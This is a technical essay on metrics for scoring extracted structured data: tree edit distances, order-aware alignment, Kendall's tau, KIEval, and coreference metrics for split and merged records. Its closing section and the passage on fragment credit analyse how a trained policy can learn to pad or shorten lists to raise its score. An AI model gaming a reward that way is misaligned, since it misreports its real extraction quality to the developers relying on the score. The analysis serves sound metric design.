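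Applied directly to the invoice's list, the formula gives (a) a score of 1. The omission in (b) adds a penalty of 0.1, which is divided by four records, so the score is 0.975. The duplicate in (c) adds 0.1/5, so the score is 0.98, and padding a list therefore lowers the score very little. Prediction (d) has the right number of records but swaps two amounts. If structure and content have equal weight, each wrong amount adds a penalty of 0.5 within a record of three fields, and the list scores about 0.92, which is lower than the score for omitting an entire invoice line in (b).

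This calculation is uncertain because it is unclear from the paper whether d includes the cost of unmatched children. A separate equation for matching the children adds the full cost of deleting or inserting each unmatched child. If d includes that cost, and removing a record costs 1, then (b) has a numerator of 1.1 and a score of 0.725. However, Wang and colleagues call d the matched distance, which suggests that it covers only the matched children.

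The documentation for Amazon Science's released code, *STED and Consistency Scoring*, repeats the formula for changing a node but omits the one with the weight of 0.1. Its worked example compares two short objects, one with "New York" in a city field and the other with "NYC" in a location field, and gives a similarity of 0.8650. Both objects have three fields, so the example doesn't show what happens when one object has more fields than the other.

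An independent implementation, mokhld's *json-semantic-diff*, does settle on one reading. It documents the weight as the penalty for each unmatched child, with 0 ignoring extra children and 1 penalizing them in full. The default of 0.1 gives 0.975 for (b) on the same assumptions as before. But the implementation compares arrays in order by default, whereas Wang and colleagues describe matching that ignores order. Its automatic setting also treats lists of objects as ordered, so a developer who wants to score invoice lines in any order has to select the unordered mode. Two STED implementations can therefore score (a) differently.

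### What the STED test covered

Wang and colleagues tested STED on 2,400 altered JSON outputs. They started with 75 usable samples of 4 to 228 fields each, taken from collections of generated quizzes and other structured output. For 2,250 of the outputs, they changed field names, reworded values without changing their meaning, or changed the meaning, each in ten steps from 10% to 100%. For the other 150, they flattened nested data or added nesting to flat data.

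They compared STED with an ordinary tree edit distance that ignored values, with BERTScore, which compares texts by the embeddings of their words, and with DeepDiff, a rule-based comparison tool. The average similarities were:

| | STED | Tree edit distance | BERTScore | DeepDiff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values reworded, same meaning | 0.981 | 1.000 | 0.960 | 0.805 |
| Values changed in meaning | 0.954 | 1.000 | 0.958 | 0.799 |
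| All field names replaced by equivalents | 0.856 | 0.759 | 0.988 | 0.913 |
| Nested data flattened | 0.051 | 0.000 | 0.897 | 0.809 |
| Flat data nested | 0.000 | 0.506 | 0.989 | 0.781 |

STED separated reworded values from changed ones better than the alternatives did, but the gap was only 0.027. Individual scores overlapped a good deal, with some reworded outputs as low as 0.918 and at least one output with a changed meaning at 1.000. In extraction a changed meaning is an error, so an average of 0.954 for changed meanings is very lenient. STED also penalized new field names much more than new meanings, whereas a scorer should do the opposite when the schema already fixes the names.

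The test doesn't cover the list errors in the invoice example. It has no category for dropped records, duplicated records or reordered lists, so it provides no direct evidence for the weight of 0.1. Wang and colleagues mention scores above 0.95 for reordering, but the 2,400 cases have no separate group for it.

*TaxoBench* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) compares the categories that AI systems create for research papers with those in published surveys. Its metric builds on STED, but adds the number of nodes in each unmatched branch to the distance and divides the total by the combined size of the two trees. For (b), the distance would be 4 out of 30 nodes, a similarity of 0.867. An omitted record with a long list of deliveries would then add more to the distance than one with only three fields, which neither reading of STED's formula guarantees.

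Even when every edit counts in full, the result can be hard to use. The seven research agents in *TaxoBench* had average distances between 72.8% and 83.9%. DeepSeek's agent, which found 4.6% of the papers the experts cited, came closer to the expert hierarchy than Gemini's, which found 15.2%. The metric compares only the categories, so it isn't meant to measure retrieval, but a reader who saw only the tree score could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

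### Near misses that name different things

Giving credit for similar text makes sense only if a small difference in spelling is a small error. That is usually true of a misread description, such as "Volt" for "Bolt", but not of codes and sizes. "M6 bolt" and "M8 bolt" are different products, but they differ in only one of seven characters, so the relabeling adds just 0.14 to the distance. One wrong digit in a ten-digit account number adds 0.10 and points to somebody else's account. The 0.5 cutoff in ANLS* would not help, because the similarity of both pairs is far above it.

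*LIFT* argues for grading the text anyway because some corrections take a user more effort than others. It reports both versions, one that counts each changed string as a single edit and one that counts character edits. That reasoning holds when someone will correct the table by hand, but the number of keystrokes needed to fix the account number is irrelevant if another program will use it without a check.

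Embeddings compare meaning instead of spelling, but the names of two related products can also be similar in meaning. A safer scorer would require exact matches for identifiers, sizes and amounts, and give partial credit only for free text. That requires a rule for each field, which neither the original TEDS nor STED provides.

### Running time on long lists

An ordered tree edit distance is fast enough for an invoice but not for the longest documents. The Zhang–Shasha algorithm compares every subtree in one tree with every subtree in the other. The largest reference in LlamaIndex's ExtractBench has 86,242 cells, so a prediction of the same size would give about 7.4 billion pairs of leaves alone. Nogler, Polak and colleagues (2025) found a faster algorithm for unit costs, but its worst-case running time still grows roughly as the number of nodes to the power of 2.69, so doubling the size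 of both trees multiplies it by more than six.

The constrained distance is easier to compute, though it still takes considerable computation. For trees with n nodes and at most d children per node, the algorithm by Hütter and colleagues takes time proportional to at most n² × d × log d. It skips many of the slow matchings between children when subtree sizes show that these matchings can't improve the result. In their experiments, it handled trees with tens of thousands of nodes.

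STED's published upper bound on running time is proportional to the number of nodes multiplied by the cube of the largest number of children. On a flat list of records, both factors grow with the list, so doubling its length raises the bound 16-fold. Amazon Science gives a smaller bound for the released code, which would rise eightfold with the same doubling. For the property register with 26,725 rows, a cubic algorithm could still need on the order of 19 trillion steps.

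When order doesn't matter, the shortcut of pairing identical rows first also works for unit-cost tree edit distance, because the distance between two records is never greater than the sum of their distances to a third.

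## Scoring lists whose order matters

Order matters in some lists, unlike in the lines of an invoice. A repair plan gives steps in the order a worker should carry them out, a transcript gives turns in the order people spoke, and a ranking puts the best item first. Assignment ignores this order, while comparing by position can penalize every item after a single omission. Sequence alignment avoids both problems by matching items at different positions, but only if the matched items come in the same order in both lists.

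### Alignment without crossings

Suppose a plan for treating a wooden door has four steps: sand, prime, paint, varnish. If the reference steps are listed in order in one column and the predicted steps in another, with a line joining each matched pair, the alignment is monotone when no two lines cross. A reference step without a line is missing from the prediction, and a predicted step without a line is surplus.

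If a model exchanges priming and painting, the lines for those two steps cross, so the alignment can keep only one of them. The program finds the best choice by dynamic programming, which builds the answer from the answers to smaller problems. Let A(i, j) be the highest total similarity between the first i reference items and the first j predicted items. It is 0 if i or j is 0, and otherwise the largest of:

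- A(i − 1, j), which leaves reference item i without a partner
- A(i, j − 1), which leaves predicted item j without a partner
- A(i − 1, j − 1) + similarity of items i and j, which pairs them

For the exchanged steps, this gives the following table, with the reference in the rows:

| | (start) | Sand | Paint | Prime | Varnish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sand | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
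| Prime | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Paint | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Varnish | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The last cell shows that three steps can match. Doubling the length of both lists makes this calculation take four times as long, a smaller increase than for optimal assignment.

Drchal's Object Aligner offers this method for ordered lists, with the same denominator as for unordered ones (pairs plus missing and surplus items). Four predictions then score as follows:

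| Prediction | By position | Assignment | Sequence alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sand, paint, prime, varnish | 2/4 = 0.50 | 1.00 | 3/5 = 0.60 |
| Prime, paint, varnish | 0 | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| Varnish, sand, prime, paint | 0 | 1.00 | 3/5 = 0.60 |
| Varnish, paint, prime, sand | 0 | 1.00 | 1/7 = 0.14 |

A misplaced step lowers the score more than an omitted one, because it counts as missing from one place and surplus in another. Leaving out the painting step guarantees a score of 0.75. Including it raises the expected score only if the model has more than a 37.5% chance of placing it correctly.

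When both lists contain the same distinct items, the number of matches equals the length of the longest increasing subsequence, which is the largest group of items in the right relative order. *OCRia-1 Technical Report* (Rangapur, Jimeno Yepes and colleagues, 2026) uses this measure in the reward for a model that transcribes document pages.

### Counting pairs in the wrong order

Kendall's tau, an older measure, looks at every pair of items and counts the inversions, which are pairs in the wrong relative order. *Non-Autoregressive Sentence Ordering* (2023) gives the formula:

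- tau = 1 − 2 × inversions / number of pairs

Four steps make six pairs. Swapping priming and painting puts one pair in the wrong order, so tau is 0.67. Reversing the whole list gives −1, and a random order gives about 0. According to *Context is Key* (2018), a paper on ordering sentences, Lapata showed in 2006 that tau correlates reliably with human judgments.

Tau and sequence alignment score long moves differently. Moving varnishing from last place to first inverts three pairs, so tau falls to 0, the expected score for a random order. The alignment score is 0.60, the same as for exchanging two neighbors, because only one step is out of place. Tau suits a ranking, where putting the worst item first is a serious mistake. Alignment better reflects the work of correcting the list, since an editor would move one line in either case.

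Tau also requires both lists to contain the same items. If the model omits sanding, a program can calculate tau for the three remaining steps, but the result is 1, so the omission needs a separate penalty.

### The Facts2Order test

Drchal tested sequence alignment on Facts2Order, a generated dataset. In each example, short sentences state, for instance, the weights of several objects, and the correct answer lists the item numbers from lightest to heaviest. A program made damaged copies of 300 correct orderings of 3 to 12 items by swapping neighbors, reversing or moving a block, deleting up to three items, or inserting up to three duplicates. With the 300 undamaged lists, this gave 4,639 pairs to score, and the test involved no language model.

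Four scorers rated each pair: sequence alignment, set matching (assignment), exact match and tau. Their average scores were:

| Change | Sequence alignment | Set matching | Exact match | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1 | 1.000 |
| Neighbors exchanged, 1 inversion | 0.737 | 1.000 | 0 | 0.852 |
| 2 inversions | 0.641 | 1.000 | 0 | 0.751 |
| 3 inversions | 0.581 | 1.000 | 0 | 0.772 |
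| 4 inversions | 0.538 | 1.000 | 0 | 0.748 |
| 1 item deleted | 0.842 | 0.842 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 items deleted | 0.684 | 0.684 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 items deleted | 0.575 | 0.575 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 duplicate inserted | 0.867 | 0.867 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 duplicates inserted | 0.769 | 0.769 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 duplicates inserted | 0.692 | 0.692 | 0 | 0 |

Only sequence alignment gave graded scores for both kinds of damage. Set matching gave a damaged list a different score from an intact one only when the length had changed. If a tie counts as half, it ranked the intact list higher 70.5% of the time, compared with 100% for sequence alignment on the reordered lists. Exact match detected every change but gave a single swap the same score as a complete reversal.

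The averages depend on list length. Exchanging two neighbors in a list of N items gives an alignment score of (N − 1)/(N + 1), which is 0.50 for three items and 0.85 for twelve. Length probably also explains why average tau rises between two and three inversions. Each inversion lowers tau the most in three-item lists, and those lists had at most two exchanges, so they are absent from the later rows.

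Tau is undefined after a deletion or insertion, so the zeros there are a convention Drchal chose. Tau on the shared items, with a penalty for missing ones, would have been a stronger competitor. The test also never combined reordering with a change of length, although a real model can easily do both. The items were plain numbers that either matched or didn't, so the test provides no evidence about records that are partly right.

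### Optimizing prompts with and without order

A second experiment tested whether an order-aware score leads to better answers. Drchal used GEPA, a program in which one language model repeatedly rewrites another model's prompt to raise a score. GPT-5 rewrote the prompts, and Gemma 4 26B and the smaller Gemma 4 E4B answered them. In one arm, GEPA used sequence alignment as the score, and in the other it used set matching. Drchal then scored both arms on new examples using sequence alignment.

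Facts2Order appeared in two versions. In the first, each item had one number to sort by. In the second, each item had several, such as a weight, a price and a length, and nothing indicated which one mattered. Natural Plan asks for a trip through several cities using only the available direct flights, and ROCStories asks for five scrambled sentences to be put back in order. The averages over ten runs were:

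| Dataset | Model | Optimized with order | Optimized without order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts2Order, one number | Gemma 4 26B | 0.980 | 0.515 |
| | Gemma 4 E4B | 0.910 | 0.589 |
| Facts2Order, several numbers | Gemma 4 26B | 0.875 | 0.390 |
| | Gemma 4 E4B | 0.808 | 0.412 |
| Natural Plan | Gemma 4 26B | 0.874 | 0.849 |
| | Gemma 4 E4B | 0.642 | 0.642 |
| ROCStories | Gemma 4 26B | 0.867 | 0.812 |
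| | Gemma 4 E4B | 0.769 | 0.709 |

In these runs GPT-5 saw only the score. Giving it a list of specific corrections as well changed no average by more than 0.022.

The large gap on Facts2Order is partly due to the starting prompt, which called for the item numbers in some order but never mentioned sorting. Set matching gave full marks to any order, so GEPA had no way to discover the task. A developer would normally write "sort by weight" in the prompt, which would probably narrow the gap a lot.

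On Natural Plan, Drchal argues that a model has to work out the cities' order anyway to satisfy the flight and time limits, so rewarding order adds little. The starting prompt also told the model to list the cities in the order visited, so both arms had that instruction from the start. ROCStories falls in between, because its starting prompt didn't mention reordering but the input said that the sentences were scrambled.

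Drchal cautions that the test score was also the reward in the order-aware arm, which may favor that arm. On the two real datasets, the usual metrics (the share of completely correct answers and, for ROCStories, tau) showed differences in the same direction. Facts2Order, which has the largest gaps, has no independent metric to check them, though a list that scores 0.39 under sequence alignment is usually badly out of order by any measure.

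### Declaring order in the schema

One document can contain both ordered and unordered lists. A meeting record might have attendees in any order and speaker turns in a fixed one, so a single rule for every array will score some of them incorrectly. Singh and colleagues, whose benchmark compares every array by position, suggest order flags for arrays as future work.

Object Aligner lets the developer choose how to match each list. In the schema, `"order": "align"` selects assignment and `"order": "fixed"`, the default, selects sequence alignment. The name `"fixed"` is a little misleading, because items can still shift position after an insertion or omission.

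A third setting covers tuples, which are lists of fixed length where each position has its own meaning. Suppose a box's width, height and depth are [40, 60, 40], and a model returns [60, 40, 40]. Assignment scores this 1, although the width and height are wrong. Sequence alignment can skip the first 40 and match 60 and 40, which gives 2/4. Tuples need to be compared position by position, which gives 1/3.

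The developer can give each position its own weight and comparison rule, and the score is the weighted average across positions. If a list begins with a tuple and continues with any number of ordinary items, the library scores the two parts separately and takes their weighted average.

### Scoring content and order separately

Another approach is to match items regardless of order and then give order a score of its own. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Infinity-Parser*, do this in the reward for a model that transcribes scanned pages. They pair paragraphs with the Hungarian algorithm, then add up three scores: one for the text, one for the number of paragraphs, and one for their order:

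- order score = 1 − inversions / largest possible number of inversions

For lists with the same items, this score is Kendall's tau rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A list that swaps priming and painting would score 5/6. *Logics-Parsing Technical Report* (2025) describes a reward that includes a separate inversion count. *Stockmark-Nemotron-3-Nano-Omni-JapanDocReader* (2026) uses matching to keep "artificial order noise" out of the scores for content and location.

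Wang and colleagues also trained models with parts of the reward left out. On English pages, the average error was 0.169 with the text score alone, 0.159 with the paragraph count added, and 0.141 with the order score added as well. On Chinese pages, it was 0.224, 0.200 and 0.197. Reading order makes up a quarter of this error measure, so training with the order score should lower the error somewhat. They report only one result for each setting, and the last improvement on Chinese pages is small enough to be chance.

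Separate scores also make finished systems easier to compare. *OmniDocBench* (2024) reports reading order separately from text, formulas and tables. On its English pages, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL-7B had nearly the same text error, 0.144 and 0.142, but their reading-order errors were 0.128 and 0.191. An average would not show which model was worse at reading order.

However, an order score needs a condition on content because, as Rangapur and colleagues point out, an empty sequence is trivially in order. Under the formula above, a page transcribed as a single paragraph has no inversions and gets full marks for order, so the other scores have to penalize the missing text.

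### What a policy learns from the wrong setting

A reward that ignores order can't train the policy to put items in the right order. Many training methods sample several outputs for the same document and favor those with higher rewards. If every sample contains the four steps for the door, they all score 1 under assignment, including the one that starts with varnishing. Whether the final model gets the order right then depends on what it learned earlier or on the prompt.

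If the reward counts order where order has no meaning, the policy has to copy the order the annotator happened to use. A model that extracts four items perfectly but lists them in random order averages only 0.45 under sequence alignment. When annotators follow no consistent rule, part of the reward is noise. When they do follow one, such as top to bottom, the policy can learn it, but its score will drop on references from a team that sorts alphabetically, even though the extracted data is just as good.

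The same problem arises when a model learns by imitating reference outputs word by word. *Joint Entity and Relation Extraction with Set Prediction Networks* (2020) notes that the standard training loss heavily penalizes small shifts in the order of extracted facts, and replaces it with a loss based on one-to-one matching. *GenIE* (2021) keeps the standard loss but sorts the facts in every training example by how early their subject appears in the text.

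The choice of rule can also affect the content. In *Conditional set generation using Seq2seq models* (2022), models learned to produce sets of labels from examples that tended to put specific labels before general ones. Reversing that order lowered F1 by 12% on average, although the correct answer was an unordered set. A consistent, sensible order in the training examples is therefore useful even when the reward ignores order.

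## Split and merged records

Assignment and sequence alignment both match each record with at most one other, but a split or merged entry involves three records. A one-to-one scorer pairs the two closest and leaves the third unmatched, so it counts a split as a partial match plus an extra record, and a merge as a partial match plus a missing record.

### Scoring the split and the merge

Prediction (e) returns the paint line as (Paint, –, –) and (–, 1, 15.00). The program pairs R4 with the second piece, which shares two of its values. Together with the nine values on the other three lines, that makes 11 matching cells. The reference has 12 cells, but the size of the prediction depends on whether the blanks count:

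- filled-in fields only: F1 = 2 × 11 / (12 + 12) = 0.917
- every declared field: F1 = 2 × 11 / (12 + 15) = 0.815

Three of the five predicted records match exactly, so F1 on whole records is 2 × 3 / (4 + 5), or 0.667. For TEDS, the shortest edit sequence deletes the description from R4 and inserts a new record node with one leaf. If the model omits the blank fields, this takes 3 edits in a tree of 18 nodes, so the score is 0.833.

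In prediction (f), the program pairs the merged record (Hinge, 2, 15.00) with the hinges record. Two values match, and the paint record counts as missing. Cell F1 is 2 × 8 / (12 + 9), or 0.762, and whole-record F1 is 2 × 2 / (4 + 3), or 0.571. TEDS is 0.706, based on one relabeling and four deletions in a tree of 17 nodes.

The other schemes give these scores, with exact comparison of values:

| | Split (e) | Merge (f) |
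|---|---|---|
| Value accuracy by path | 0.833 | 0.667 |
| Field-value pairs without positions, F1 | 1.00 | 0.857 |
| Cell F1, filled-in fields only | 0.917 | 0.762 |
| Cell F1, every declared field | 0.815 | 0.762 |
| Whole-record F1 | 0.667 | 0.571 |
| ANLS* | 0.846 | 0.667 |
| Object Aligner | 0.733 | 0.667 |
| Stickler, threshold 0.7 | 0.750 | 0.667 |
| TEDS, unit costs | 0.833 | 0.706 |

All of them rank the split above the merge. That seems right, because the split keeps all 12 values, while the merge loses three and gives the hinges the wrong price.

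How much the split lowers the score depends mostly on the rule for absent fields. A prediction that leaves out the paint line has a cell F1 of 0.857. The split scores higher than that if only filled-in fields count. If every declared field counts, as in LlamaIndex's ExtractBench, it scores lower, even though it contains every value on the invoice. Writing out the nulls also reverses the order under TEDS. The split then takes 5 edits in a tree of 21 nodes and scores 0.762, just below the 0.765 for an omitted line.

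Longer records widen the gap. Suppose a list has one record with 20 fields, and only its description ends up in a separate record. Cell F1 is 0.95 if blanks don't count and 0.63 if they do, because the separate record has 19 blank fields.

Ordinary tree edit distance can also penalize errors too little, because edits can regroup values under new record nodes. Splitting a 20-field record in half without reordering its fields counts as only 3 edits, compared with 21 under the constrained distance.

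### Counting corrections with KIEval

Khang and colleagues designed KIEval for companies that load extracted data into a database and pay people to fix the mistakes. It pairs predicted and reference records, which they call groups, so that as many values as possible agree. Values that belong to no list, such as the shop's name, form one special group. KIEval then computes three scores:

- entity F1, which counts the matching values inside paired groups
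- group F1, which counts the groups in which every value matches and nothing is left over
- correction-cost score = TP / (TP + errors), where TP is the number of matching values

The errors are the substitutions, additions and deletions that would turn the prediction into the reference. Within a pair, a wrong price is one substitution. Ordinary F1 counts it twice, as a false positive and a false negative, but counts an absent price only once. On the invoice, one wrong price gives an F1 of 22/24 (0.917) and one absent price gives 22/23 (0.957). The score based on these errors is 11/12 in both cases, since a person has to type one number either way.

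The split in (e) needs one addition and one deletion, so its correction-cost score is 11/13, or 0.846. The merge in (f) needs one substitution and three additions, so its score is 8/12, or 0.667. Both equal the ANLS* scores in the table, because the two formulas divide by the same total when each value either matches or doesn't. KIEval has no operation for moving a value, so a detached description counts as two corrections even if an editor could move it in one step.

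Khang and colleagues illustrate the effect with a receipt for six menu items, each with a name and a price. The prediction omits one price and puts another, for a "Lipton Pitcher", in a separate record. All 11 returned values occur in the reference, so plain entity F1 is 2 × 11 / (12 + 11), or 95.65%. Only the missing price lowers this score, since the detached price still counts as correct. After pairing, 10 values are in the right group and three corrections remain, so the score is 10/13, or 76.92%.

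The reported score for whole items is 4/7, or 57.14%. This is the correction-cost formula applied to groups, where four are correct, two need to be changed and one needs to be deleted. Group F1, as the paper defines it, would be 8/13, or 61.5%.

On the 100 test receipts in CORD, the three trained models scored:

| | Group F1 | Correction-cost score | Substitutions | Additions | Deletions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
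| LayoutXLM | 82.68 | 89.02 | 37 | 59 | 57 |
| LayoutLMv3 | 82.11 | 88.15 | 53 | 56 | 56 |
| Donut | 68.26 | 79.70 | 124 | 78 | 78 |

The small drop in entity F1 after pairing implies that few values had moved from one item to another, even though additions and deletions nearly balance. Only about 34 of LayoutXLM's values and 6 of Donut's were correct but in the wrong item. The comparison is also unfair to Donut, which received only the image of each receipt, while the other two received the correct text.

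On SROIE, a collection of receipts with four single fields and no lists, Donut had 447 false positives and false negatives but needed 228 corrections, because 219 of its errors were substitutions, which each count as both a false positive and a false negative. Its tree edit score, which gives partial credit for similar text, was 96.17, and its entity F1 was 83.85.

They also consider a workflow in which people check only the model's low-confidence values. Those reviewers can replace or delete a value, but they won't notice a missing one unless they read the whole document. A merge is therefore harder to repair than a split. In (f), three of the four corrections are additions, compared with one of two in (e).

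### What coreference research learned

Coreference researchers have argued for decades about how to score splits and merges, because their systems can easily split one group of phrases in two or merge two groups into one. Their metrics also apply to the invoice if we treat each record as a group and each value as a member. This works here because all 12 values are different.

CEAF pairs groups one-to-one. In the version that counts shared members, it equals cell F1 on filled-in fields. Three other metrics let several fragments earn credit:

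- MUC counts the links needed to hold a group together. A record with three values needs two links, and each break loses one.
- B-cubed asks, for each value, what share of its reference record appears with it in the same predicted record. Summed over the paint line in (e), this gives (1² + 2²) / 3, or 1.67 out of 3. Precision does the same from the predicted side.
- LEA counts every pair of values that belong together and weights each group by its size.

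Moosavi and Strube (2016) introduced LEA in *Which Coreference Evaluation Metric Do You Trust?* and gave an example that counts against one-to-one matching. Eight phrases in a news text refer to the American administration. One system finds all eight but splits them into two groups of four, while another finds only the first four. CEAF, which matches one-to-one, gives the first system 50.0 and the second 66.7, even though the second omits half the phrases. B-cubed (66.7 and 40.0) and MUC (92.3 and 60.0) both rank the first system higher.

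The invoice shows the same effect on a smaller scale. In the last row below, an extreme case, the model puts each of the 12 values in its own record.

| | CEAF | B-cubed | MUC | LEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (e) R4 is split in two | 0.917 | 0.941 | 0.933 | 0.873 |
| (e) without the record (Paint, –, –) | 0.957 | 0.925 | 0.933 | 0.909 |
| (f) R3 and R4 are merged | 0.762 | 0.730 | 0.714 | 0.667 |
| Every value in its own record | 0.333 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 |

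Deleting the correct value "Paint" raises the CEAF score and lowers only the B-cubed score. MUC and LEA give this stray description no credit because a fragment with one value contains no links.

A metric that is lenient toward merges can give a high score to a system that merges everything. Luo (2005), in *On Coreference Resolution Performance Metrics*, proposed CEAF because MUC and B-cubed let one group count more than once. In Luo's example, 12 phrases belong to three groups, and a system puts them all into one. B-cubed gives the system 100% recall although it found none of the three groups, while CEAF gives it 41.7%. Moosavi and Strube put every annotated phrase in a standard test set into one group and got a MUC score of 87.9, while the best system they tested scored 72.6.

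The metrics also differ on which splits are worst. MUC depends only on the number of pieces, and the version of CEAF that weights all groups equally gives the same score for halving a group of 20 as for halving a group of 4. Moosavi and Strube concede that people would also find some of these splits hard to rank.

### Relaxing the one-to-one rule

The framework by Chen and colleagues turns this dispute into a setting, because the number of partners a record may have is a separate choice from the similarity measure and the denominator. Counting equal fields and ignoring blanks, the invoice scores:

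| Pairs allowed | Split (e) | Merge (f) |
|---|---|---|
| One-to-one | 0.917 | 0.762 |
| Several predicted records per reference record | 1.00 | 0.762 |
| Several reference records per predicted record | 0.917 | 0.857 |
| No limit on either side | 1.00 | 0.857 |

The second setting removes the penalty for splits, and the third removes part of the penalty for merges. With no limit, both predictions get the same score as they would if scored as bags of field-value pairs.

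Chen and colleagues note that most metrics use one-to-one matching because systems usually try to return one object for each reference object. They see a case for relaxing this constraint when the output and the reference use different units, for example when a model returns single phrases but the reference stores sets of phrases.

However, adding up the pairs overcounts duplicates. In (c), both bolt lines would match R1, giving 15 matching cells against 12 in the reference, a recall of 1.25. In *Redefining Instance Matching*, Großkopf, Kundu and colleagues (2026) solve this problem for image segmentation, where a program outlines each object in a picture. They count each reference object once, as found or missed, however many fragments match it. They then join the fragments and measure how well the joined shape covers the object. By this method, the two pieces in (e) would count as one correct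 record, since together they contain exactly the values of R4.

Evaluations of template filling, in which a system completes a form for each event in a news report, have mostly kept one-to-one matching but changed what counts as a match. In MUC-4, a 1992 competition on reports of terrorist attacks, two templates could pair only if they agreed at least partly on an identifying field such as the target or the perpetrator. Scorers had seen accidental pairings in the previous competition. If the invoice scorer required a matching description, it would pair R4 with (Paint, –, –) instead of the larger piece, and cell F1 for the split would fall to 0.833.

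Another rule comes from a task in which each role in an event has a set of phrases. It gives full credit to any non-empty subset of the correct set and no credit to a set with any wrong member. Applied to records, it would give (–, 1, 15.00) full credit as the paint line and the merged record none. Chen and colleagues find the rule too harsh for most purposes.

### When fragments deserve credit

Many-to-one matching is fair when the boundary of a record is set by convention. Großkopf and colleagues recommend it when an object can legitimately be split, such as a long, thin shape recovered as several adjacent pieces. They reserve one-to-one matching for when the exact assignment matters and the annotations are clear.

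Page transcription has many such conventions, since two systems can transcribe the same text perfectly but break it into different paragraphs. *OmniDocBench* therefore merges neighboring paragraphs as long as this improves the match. *MinerU2.5-Pro* (2026) introduced version 1.6 of the benchmark, which tries several ways of dividing the output and keeps the one with the best score. According to the paper, Gemini 3 Pro and Flash benefited substantially from the change.

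Even so, how the reference is divided matters. *RankShift* (Afolabi and Lee, 2026) ranked 16 models on OmniDocBench using the same annotations in two formats, JSON and Markdown, which divide the page differently. Kendall's tau between the two rankings was 0.77 when each page was treated as a single string, but 0.30 with one-to-one matching and 0.40 with the redesigned matching. GLM-OCR came 2nd under one combination of format and matching and 13th under another. These figures are uncertain because there were only 16 models. The Markdown version also omits and rewrites some blocks, so block boundaries don't explain the whole difference.

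Merging is also less harmful in transcription than in invoice extraction, because two joined paragraphs still contain the same text, while two joined invoice records can give a product the wrong price.

Research on finding text in photographs shows that giving credit for fragments can make a ranking unfair. DetEval, an older scoring protocol, accepts several boxes for one piece of text and one box for several pieces. *Tightness-aware Evaluation Protocol for Scene Text Detection* (2019) objects that this counts many fragments as correct, which is unfair to a system that draws one perfect box. It also objects that a single rough box can get credit for all the text inside it. *PopEval* (2019) criticizes DetEval for giving every split and merge the same weight, regardless of the circumstances.

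The objection is stronger for extracted records. If any number of fragments can match one reference record, a model that puts all 12 invoice values in separate records scores 1, even though its output doesn't show what the paint costs. A model that can't reliably match prices to products would score best by never combining them. If it were trained on this score, it could learn to pad its output with fragments.

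A scorer can limit the damage by joining fragments only if they are next to each other and no field has two values. It would then join the two halves of the paint line but not the duplicate bolts. It would still join a list of single values, so it also needs to penalize each extra fragment, as B-cubed does.

### Accepting more than one reference

A better remedy is often to specify the acceptable divisions in advance. Suppose the invoice lists paint at 15.00, including 3.00 for delivery. One annotator might write a single record, (Paint, 1, 15.00), and another might write two, (Paint, 1, 12.00) and (Delivery, 1, 3.00). If the reference contains both readings, the program can score the prediction against each and keep the higher result. Either reading then gets full marks, while the accidental split in (e) still scores 0.917. Ten such lines would produce 1,024 complete references, so annotators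 should store the alternatives for each line separately.

*ExtractBench Pro* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to single values. Its scorer accepts the expected value or any listed alternate, which allows for variations in a supplier's name but not for different ways of dividing a line into records.

A developer who controls the schema can remove the ambiguity instead. When several extraction systems disagreed on a field in the original ExtractBench and more than one reading was defensible, Zhang and colleagues attributed the disagreement to the schema and made its description more specific until the systems agreed. For the paint, this sentence would be enough: "Return one record per printed line, and include delivery in the amount."

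## Which scores rise when a policy pads or shortens its lists

A split entry adds a record to a list by accident, but a policy can also learn to add or omit records because doing so raises its score. Training reinforces whatever scores higher, so this can happen without any planning by the policy. Which it learns depends on whether one more guessed record raises the score on average, and for most scores we can work that out with a little algebra.

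### When one more guess pays

Let q be the probability that a guess matches a reference record that the policy's list doesn't contain yet. Recall divides by the length of the reference list, which the policy can't change, so adding any guess with q above zero raises expected recall.

F1 is 2m/n, where m is the number of matched records and n is the sum of the two list lengths. One more guess adds 1 to n and, on average, q to m. The new value, 2(m + q)/(n + 1), is higher than the old one if q is greater than m/n:

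- under F1, a guess pays if q > F1 / 2

At an F1 of 0.6, adding a guess that has a 30% chance of being right leaves the expected F1 unchanged. The same threshold applies when scoring cells, using the expected share of the new record's cells that are right instead of the chance that a single guess is right.

F-beta is a version of F1 in which a beta above 1 gives more weight to recall, and a beta below 1 gives more weight to precision:

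- F-beta = (1 + beta²) × matched / (predicted + beta² × reference)
- under F-beta, a guess pays if q > F-beta / (1 + beta²)

Object Aligner, the library by Drchal, divides by D, the total number of matched, missing and surplus records. A right guess turns a missing record into a matched one and leaves D unchanged, while a wrong guess adds 1 to D. If records either match fully or not at all, adding a guess raises the expected score when its probability of being right, q, exceeds m / (m + D + 1), where m is the number of matched records. On long lists this threshold approaches s / (1 + s), where s is the current score. F1 equals 2s / (1 + s), so the threshold is half of F1, the same as when scoring with F1 itself.

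The next table checks these rules on a reference list of ten records and a prediction of ten, six of them right.

| | Current score | After a guess with q = 20% | After a guess with q = 40% | Break-even q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.600 | 0.620 | 0.640 | 0% |
| F-beta, beta = 2 | 0.600 | 0.608 | 0.627 | 12% |
| F1 | 0.600 | 0.590 | 0.610 | 30% |
| Matched / (matched + missing + surplus) | 0.429 | 0.420 | 0.440 | 29% |
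| F-beta, beta = 0.5 | 0.600 | 0.574 | 0.593 | 48% |
| Precision | 0.600 | 0.564 | 0.582 | 60% |

Lowering beta is therefore a simple way to discourage padding, but it also discourages honest guesses. With a beta of 0.5, a policy scores higher if it leaves out a line it has a 40% chance of reading correctly.

The F1 threshold falls with the score, so padding helps most where a model does worst. In LlamaIndex's ExtractBench, Zhang and colleagues found that every vision-language model scored below 10% on tables with more than a thousand rows, and that most systems stopped early. At an F1 of 10%, adding a row raises the score if more than 5% of its cells are right.

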